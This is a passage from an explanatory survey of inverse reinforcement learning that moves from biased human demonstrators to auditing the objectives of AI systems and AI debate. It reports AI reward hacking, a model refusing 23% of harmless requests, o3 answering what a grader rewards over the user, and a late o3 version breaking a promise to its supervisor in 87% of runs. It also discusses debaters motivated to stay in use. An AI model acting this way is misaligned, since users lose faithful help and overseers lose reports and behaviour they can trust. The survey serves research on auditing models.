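*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, because a yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one.

Comparing two lists of rewards by the straight-line distance between them would be misleading. The original and shaped rewards in the two rooms are 4.9 apart but rank all policies identically. Dividing the original rewards by 100 gives a list that is only 0.02 from its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite order.

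Skalse and Abate's measure removes the irrelevant differences first. It works as follows.

1. Among all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from the given one, find the one closest to zero.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Do the same for the second reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the results.

The first step turns both the original and shaped rewards into 0 for staying in A, −0.25 for leaving A, 0.75 for staying in B and −0.5 for leaving B, so the distance between them is 0. The largest possible distance is 1. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. When it is small, a learner that chooses a better policy according to one reward can't lose much according to the other, but when it is large, some such choice loses a lot.

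The next table applies this measure to an observer who knows that staying is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The observer correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 4 and knows the agent's exact choice probabilities. The agent's discount factor is 0.5.

| Discount factor assumed | Inferred reward for leaving A | Inferred reward for leaving B | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
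| 0.55 | −0.67 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | −6.5 | 6 | 0.81 |

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, staying in B would be worth 10, so only a very large penalty could explain why it sometimes hesitates at the door. A learner that used the rewards in the last row with the agent's real discount factor would stay in A and leave B, which is the opposite of the best policy. A wrong belief about the door has a similar effect. If the door opens from A three-quarters of the time but the observer thinks it always opens, the inferred penalty is 0.71.

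A small error does little harm here because the observer knows two of the rewards. Without them, the observer can choose one number per room freely, and assuming a discount factor of 0.55 can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Setting the numbers to 100 for B and 0 for A gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly at 0.55. At 0.5, that reward has the same effect as an extra penalty of 5 for every step that ends in B, so a learner would avoid B.

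### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, set this ambiguity aside by assuming that a few parameters describe the reward and that the data would determine them if the model of the person were correct. They measure the error in that model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

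Their first result is negative. When actions are continuous, then for any finite set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator whose choice probabilities are as close as desired to the assumed ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is almost 0 they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees them pick 1 infers that θ is about 1, even when it is almost 0. The interval can be so narrow that the assumed model of the person hardly differs from the true one.

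Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's errors must fall exactly on the actions that the observer happens to record. Their second result rules such cases out by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards, with a curvature of at least some constant c. Then

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the models

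where the second average is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

Roughly, under this condition, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

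Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that the reward is rarely unique in practice, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. The condition and the uniqueness assumption are connected, because shaping changes the rewards without changing any choice probability. If every reward in the table is a free parameter, the log-probabilities are therefore flat in some directions and the condition fails. The guarantee can apply only once other knowledge has removed the ambiguity, as the two known rewards did above.

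A proportionate error can also be large. For a wrong belief about the transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of that error times 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)². Their grid world has five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, so the multiplier is 100,000. The errors they observed were much smaller than such bounds allow.

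In those experiments, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued the future, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the strength of the bias. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer only the pad's horizontal position, which made this an easy case. The estimate improved steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a copy of the players' behaviour.

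### Temptation

Some researchers try to reduce the error by modelling a particular bias. Evans and colleagues, whose program infers an agent's beliefs and preferences together, also allow for hyperbolic discounting. The program covers both naïve and sophisticated agents, and infers an agent's preferences along with how strongly it discounts.

In one test, a walker goes to a doughnut chain on two trips and to a vegetarian café on one. A standard model that allows for random errors but not time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. But on that trip the walker takes a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop, so the program gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café.

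Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed with the program. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Another experiment gave clearer support. Its 120 participants learned that the walker knew which places were open, and they saw earlier trips to the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the walker's next route.

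### Limited attention

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. The driver is more likely to notice a set of objects if noticing it leads to a better plan, and less likely if the set is large. Each type of object, such as ice, also has a bias weight that makes the driver more or less likely to notice objects of that type.

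The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases on a small grid and observed each on 125 trips. They could estimate the biases towards ice and traffic cones well, but the bias towards parked cars less well. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the trip ends, so even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually notices one in the way. The most dangerous biases are therefore the hardest to detect, because drivers have the strongest reason to overcome them.

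A standard inverse reinforcement learning model was fitted to 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. The model could adjust a bonus for driving on ice, the amount of random error and the discount factor, but no setting of these parameters reproduced the driver's behaviour. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The model failed because the driver didn't like ice but hadn't planned for it.

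The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. In all these tests, the method was given the true reward and inferred only the bias. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both and testing on human drivers to future work.

### Agents who are still learning

A person trying out film genres doesn't yet know which ones they like. The guarantees that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for such cases depend on how the person learns.

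If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best but not how much better it is. For example, a learner who always picks the first action has no regret whether that action is worth 1 and the rest 0, or all actions are worth the same. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always predicts that the learner's last choice was the best one has a total loss at most 1 greater than the learner's.

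If the learner's choices approach a Boltzmann-rational policy, the observer can also use the standard method to recover the differences in value from choice frequencies. For example, suppose someone picks between two genres at random for 20 evenings, then picks thrillers 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2 with β = 1. The overall frequencies imply a difference of only 1.4 after 100 evenings and 1.9 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error approaches zero if the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough. Their paper has no experiments and leaves open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of error.

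### Planning depth that changes with the situation

The adversarial method AIRL assumes that people look indefinitely far ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead use several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A second network learns how much weight to give each planner in each state. They tested the method on 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a motorway-overtaking game. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly in episodes not used for training.

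| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, varying by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing game, most of the improvement over standard AIRL came from having any limit on planning depth. In the overtaking game, letting the depth vary by state mattered more. Simple copying still predicted actions best.

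The better planner hardly changed the inferred reward. The new method's rewards had a correlation of 0.75 with standard AIRL's in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Rewards from two runs of the new method had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planner altered the reward only slightly more than rerunning the same method. The players' true rewards are unknown, so the study can't show that the new estimates are more accurate.

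Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with players' questionnaire answers. Players whose depth varied less reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for game scores.

### When a bias helps the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. They used simulated people because they could not have checked the inferred reward against a real person's true reward. They altered one part of the Bellman equation at a time to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. An observer who knew the exact bias then used Bayes' rule to infer the reward.

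In 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards each, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the observer learned more about the reward than from a rational agent. With demonstrations of 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism was the most informative.

A driving simulation shows how this happens. A car had to merge between two others, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, but those who planned three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed and swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The probability the observer gave to the true weight averaged 25% (geometric mean) with the seven-step drivers, no better than guessing, and 50% with the three-step drivers.

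The benefit depends on knowing the agent's bias. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward was often worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further off, and the observer concludes that the larger one isn't worth much more.

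Both findings arise because a biased agent's behaviour depends on its reward differently from a perfect agent's. Suppose an observer of the two rooms knows every reward except the penalty for leaving A, which is really 0.5. A perfect agent with a discount factor of 0.5 leaves A under any penalty below 1, so an observer who sees it leave learns only that the penalty is below 1. A short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.25 leaves only if the penalty is below 0.33, so it stays. An observer who knows this agent's discount factor can correctly conclude that the penalty is at least 0.33, but one who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 wrongly concludes that it is at least 1.

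An observer who guesses 0.3 still correctly concludes that the penalty is at least 0.43. Chan and colleagues likewise found that identifying the type of bias was often enough, without knowing its exact strength. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than the Boltzmann model. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, because the unknown rewards in these random environments consisted of only three numbers, each with four possible values, which left little room for shaping.

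## Inferring the objectives of AI systems from what they do

A developer can rerun an AI model in the same situation with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person. The developer can also copy a trained model, give it the same prompt thousands of times and put it in any environment that a computer can simulate. A language model's text generation is also easy to describe as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and each action fully determines the next state. In some experiments the researchers trained the model themselves, so they know the training reward and can check an inferred reward against it.

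But a model may not pursue the reward it was trained on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded in training for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals produced the same behaviour in training, so a method that inferred "collect the coin" would match the training reward but predict the wrong behaviour if the coin were elsewhere.

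### Recovering a reward against toxicity

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover a known training reward from language models. They used the 70-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. The experiment had four steps.

1. Build a classifier that scores how toxic (abusive or hateful) a text is, and use the negative of its score as the training reward.
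2. Train each language model by reinforcement learning to earn that reward.
3. Pair non-toxic texts, which stand for the trained model's output, with toxic texts, which stand for the output of the model before this training.
4. Freeze the original language model and fit a single linear layer on top of its internal representation of a text, so that the non-toxic text in each pair scores higher.

The last step adapts the maximum margin methods described earlier. It sets a target gap of at least 5 points between the two texts for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, and penalises pairs in the wrong order more heavily. The researchers used 1,500 labelled sentences for fitting and 500 for testing, half of them toxic.

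The inferred rewards classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The paper's summary reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, meaning here the labels on toxic and non-toxic sentences. The researchers then retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before any of this training, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one.

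For the larger model, the three figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original training had hardly changed this model's behaviour, yet its inferred reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. Some of that accuracy therefore probably came from the labelled sentences and the larger model's richer representation of text, rather than from the trained model's behaviour. The inferred rewards also matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, which one wouldn't expect of a faithful copy. But when the smaller model's original training had gone badly, accuracy fell to 50%, so the result depended partly on the quality of that training.

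Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards performed similarly well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly favoured non-toxic text. The researchers consider this a strength because a developer can choose whichever reward suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model has. The study found a reward that predicts which texts count as toxic, but it did not establish what the models pursue.

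### Keeping a distribution over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward. They trained seven models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, to avoid toxic text. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the original.

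The method treats a whole continuation as one action. It represents each text by a list of features φ, taken from the language model's internal states, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ. It treats each pair of texts as a Bradley–Terry comparison in which somebody preferred the trained model's text. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. The method divides the pairs into five batches and uses the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

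Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the posterior's volume. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, this fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. The share of pairs ranked correctly barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. They conclude that the later rounds ruled out rewards that had fitted equally well.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the method approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the data contain information only about the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the true variance of the difference between them stays at 2 no matter how many pairs are observed. But after 99 observations of the sum, each with a variance of 1, the approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and their difference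 a variance of 0.02, so the volume shrinks even though the data contain no information about the difference.

Retraining gave better evidence of improvement. When the researchers trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

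An auditor can also use the spread of the posterior to detect unfamiliar texts. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward was higher for an affected output than for a clean one 86 to 88% of the time, while an ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance at separating them. High variance suggests that the inferred reward may be unreliable on such texts, but it is not evidence about the model's motives.

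The method was less accurate when the training reward was for helpfulness, ranking about 73% of pairs correctly for models of both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In both settings it produces a range of rewards that predict which text came from the trained model. It would infer the same range from a model that had only picked up a habit of avoiding certain words.

### Looking for reward hacking in the inferred reward

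A developer may suspect that training on a flawed reward has given a model bad habits, such as padding its answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from the change in the model's behaviour, then searches that reward for signs of such habits. It starts from the formula behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

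To estimate this from samples alone, the method mixes one answer from the trained model with four from the original and trains a neural network to identify the trained model's answer. Suppose there are only two candidates, and training has made the first four times as likely and left the probability of the second unchanged. The first then has an 80% chance of being the trained model's answer. To give that probability, the network must score the first answer log 4, or about 1.4, above the second. This gap equals the difference in their rewards divided by β. The constant for the prompt cancels, as it does in DPO.

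Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, trained with five different reward models whose rewards they treated as the true ones. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the inferred rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare the new models' answers with those of the models trained on the true rewards. The new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

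The search for reward hacking then works as follows.

1. Split the network's final internal representation into a large set of features, few of which are active for any one answer. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns the features.
2. Write the reward as a sum of contributions from these features, which gives a scorecard for each answer.
3. Collect 100 to 500 answers that people have identified as reward hacking.
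4. Flag every feature that raises the reward on those answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual.

In models that padded their answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: needless elaboration, repetition, caveats and list-like padding. Across three kinds of reward hacking, the flagged part of the reward ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the training reward and 58 to 79% for simple rules such as measuring length. Retraining an over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8% and slightly increased its refusals of harmful ones.

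An auditor has to know roughly what the hacking looks like before starting, because the third step needs examples of it, a limit that Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. They also say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward. *IR³* finds a reward that predicts outputs and breaks that reward into readable parts. The formula would give the same reward for any model with the same output probabilities, whatever internal process produces them.

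The inferred reward also leaves out anything the original and trained models have in common. If both flatter the user in 90% of their answers, training has made flattery no more likely, and the inferred reward for it is zero. Every method that compares a trained model with its starting point has this limitation.

### What past behaviour can't predict

Auditors usually want to know a model's objective so they can predict what the model will do in new conditions. In the medical AI example described earlier, that prediction can fail even when the auditor knows the objective, because the AI's beliefs about cause and effect are still unknown. Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much past behaviour can narrow the prediction.

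We want to predict which of two treatments the AI will choose once another drug holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. In the earlier data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure without the other drug. Among them, the outcome that the AI tries to achieve occurred in everyone on the first treatment and half of those on the second. That is 40% of all patients on the first treatment and 20% of all patients on the second.

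The AI could believe anything about the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen what happens to them at that blood pressure. So it might expect a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100% on the first treatment, and from 20% to 80% on the second. Its estimate of the first treatment's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the auditor can't rule out either choice.

If 80% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 80 to 100% and 40 to 60%, so the AI would be certain to choose the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value. If the limits don't rule out a choice, some set of beliefs that fits all the earlier behaviour would lead the AI to make it. Data from more environments can narrow the limits. But if the AI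 learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice.

Uncertainty about the objective widens the limits further. Suppose the AI has learned its own idea of recovery, and a patient who is healthy by the official measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the AI's. The first treatment's lowest possible advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If the auditor knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the official measure, the lowest possible advantage is −100 points and the past behaviour is useless. These theorems show that even knowing a model's objective might predict little, though they don't identify that objective.

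### Goals left over from earlier training

A researcher can often put an artificial agent in new conditions and watch what it does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and 96 learned to find one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, placing each pair in 100 mazes and recording which object the agent reached first.

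The training did not determine these choices, but the agents made them fairly consistently. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second.

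To predict an agent's preferences from its training history, Brown and Young assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object changes those values until their sum reaches a fixed level. In the simplest version, all features gain value equally fast. If the fixed level is 4, the values are as follows.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
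|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so the second stage needs to add only 2 more, split between black and cross. The agent then prefers the red cross, even though its most recent training rewarded it for finding the black one. An observer who knew only the latest training reward would predict the wrong choice, and one who only compared the agent before and after the second stage would miss the value it still places on red.

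The full model estimates how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. It uses 57 parameters for 298 agents, some of which also trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

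This study comes closer to showing what an agent pursues because it separates features that occurred together in training and tests which one the agent follows. The evidence comes from one type of neural network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They used the answers to infer how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. In eight training runs, the starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method did. These weights summarise the models' choices of phrase and can't reveal an objective that the researchers left out of the formula.

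Watching a model in a new environment can also leave its goal unclear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It might have valued the key or mistakenly assumed that a key must be useful. The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid and traces of planned moves. They argue that behaviour alone isn't enough, partly because a model with bad goals may behave well when that serves those goals.

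### Setting the grader against the user

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a grader, an automated process that scores each output. A model might learn to do what the user wants, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what the user wants. In one case, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

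Prompts like this are an unreliable test, since a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer the testers seem to want. The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose two ways of doing the same thing, such as building a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
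2. Train one copy of the model on documents that describe a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents that describe the reverse.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of using comprehensions from the first's.

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. It is zero for a model that uses comprehensions 80% of the time out of habit, because the habit affects both copies equally.

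The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences because a model may otherwise infer that everyone agrees. In an early trial, a model that had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how the researchers also matched the length, number and tone of the documents about each party.

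The researchers checked the method on models whose objectives they had chosen. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's largest gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

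They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed much less.

Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task that it could not complete without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

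| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An auditor who saw only the honest behaviour might have concluded that the model valued keeping promises.

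Of the studies described here, this one gives the most direct evidence about what a language model pursues, because the researchers changed what the model believed about the objective and its behaviour changed accordingly. The conclusions cover only the kinds of task tested. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

The method doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might seek one to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking. To tell them apart, researchers would have to instil beliefs under which these motivations also lead to different actions.

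## What the transcript of a debate reveals about objectives

Højmark and colleagues had to change what models believed about their grader. In AI debate, the grader is known, because two AI systems argue in front of a judge who picks a winner. The debaters also give reasons for what they recommend, which a driver or a maze-running agent never does. A debate transcript therefore looks like a promising source of evidence about an AI system's objectives.

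### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers too complicated for them to check alone. The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information.
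5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning.

For example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of either point, but can judge the argument once it has reached a simple enough question.

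Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, along with the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting all the primes.

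Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge alone identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though its opponent could pick whichever wrong digit worked best.

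Irving and colleagues proposed debate to help people make better judgements for training AI systems, not to expose the debaters' goals. A reader of a transcript might want to know what the debater is pursuing, what the judge values, and which answer is true. If Bob wins the holiday debate, that is some evidence that Bali is the better choice and that the judge cares about warm weather, but it shows very little about Bob except that he found a winning argument.

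### The transcript as behaviour

To apply inverse reinforcement learning, an observer can treat a debate as one debater's Markov decision process. The state is the question and the text so far, an action is a statement, and the reward is the verdict, which comes only at the end. The opponent's replies and the judge's reactions take the place of the transition probabilities. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model both debaters at once, as a zero-sum game in which each sees everything said so far. They assume that each debater wants to win, but an observer who wants to infer the objective has to ask what other objectives would lead to the same statements.

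Suppose one debater wants only to win. Another wants to stay in use, and knows that its developer will keep it with probability 0.9 if it wins and 0.4 if it loses. If a statement gives a debater a probability W of winning, it is worth W to the debater that wants only to win. To the one that wants to stay in use, it is worth

0.9W + 0.4(1 − W) = 0.4 + 0.5W

Both debaters prefer the statement with the highest W, so if they are optimal and break ties in the same way, they write identical transcripts. If they are Boltzmann-rational with the same β, the debater that wants to stay in use is a little less consistent, because the gaps between its options are half as large. But an observer who doesn't know β can't tell whether smaller gaps or more noise made it less consistent.

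The same argument applies to any goal that winning helps achieve, including good ones. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible when both sides play as well as possible. If so, a debater that values truth and one that values only victory would make the same statements. The better debate works at finding true answers, the less we can infer from a transcript about why the debater was truthful.

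A debater's position can tell us even less about its objective than its choice of argument does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. In one debate, one copy argued that a family was travelling to colonise new planets as missionaries, and the other argued that the family wanted to make money. Both copies had the same training and reward function, so their disagreement shows only that the experimenters gave them different sides.

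The transcript may also omit the debater's reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate to train models with feedback from other AI systems. It instructs debaters to think step by step in a section hidden from the opponent and the judge, then to respond in at most 150 words. An observer who can read the private section has more evidence than the judge, although training can also shape what the debater writes there.

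### When the debater picks its side

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a debater holds some view X. If the experimenters tell the debater to argue for X, it will do so whether or not it holds X, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

If the debater can pick its own side, as in the original proposal, the choice carries some information. But a debater that wants to win will lean towards the side it expects the judge to favour. Suppose it argues for X 80% of the time when it holds X and 60% of the time when it doesn't. After seeing it argue for X, the observer should raise the probability that it holds X to

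0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

A choice to argue against X would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 33%, because the debater would be giving up the easier side. Five independent choices of X would raise it to 81%. But if the debater chose X each time because it expected the same judge to like X, the choices would not be independent and the observer would be overconfident. Even if the observer were certain of the debater's view, such as that Bali is better than Alaska, the observer still would not know what the debater is trying to achieve by stating it.

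Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured how much a judge can affect this choice. They asked four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 300 moral and opinion questions. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. They treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs, though they acknowledge this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

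The researchers then asked each model to choose a side to defend in front of a judge whose described character clashed with the model's own answer. For instance, a model that put duty before retribution might face a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when the question did not describe the judge. An observer who took the chosen side as the model's own view would often have been mistaken, because the choice depended on what the model expected the judge to favour.

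In other debates, the models had to argue both sides of every question to a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when their side matched their earlier answers. This suggests that even when a debater can't choose a side, we can learn its view by making it argue both and seeing which it argues more persuasively.

But another explanation fits. Suppose all four models and the judge think it is wrong for an official to take a bribe. The side against bribery will then usually win, whichever model argues it, and every model will seem more persuasive when arguing for what it believes. Making each model argue both sides allows a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't remove this effect. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so much of the outcome depended on the question and the judge.

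The quality of individual arguments also did not show which ones matched the models' beliefs. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's earlier answers as clearer and more relevant. An observer who assumed that models argue best for what they believe would have inferred one belief from the arguments and the opposite belief from the verdicts.

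### Values in the text

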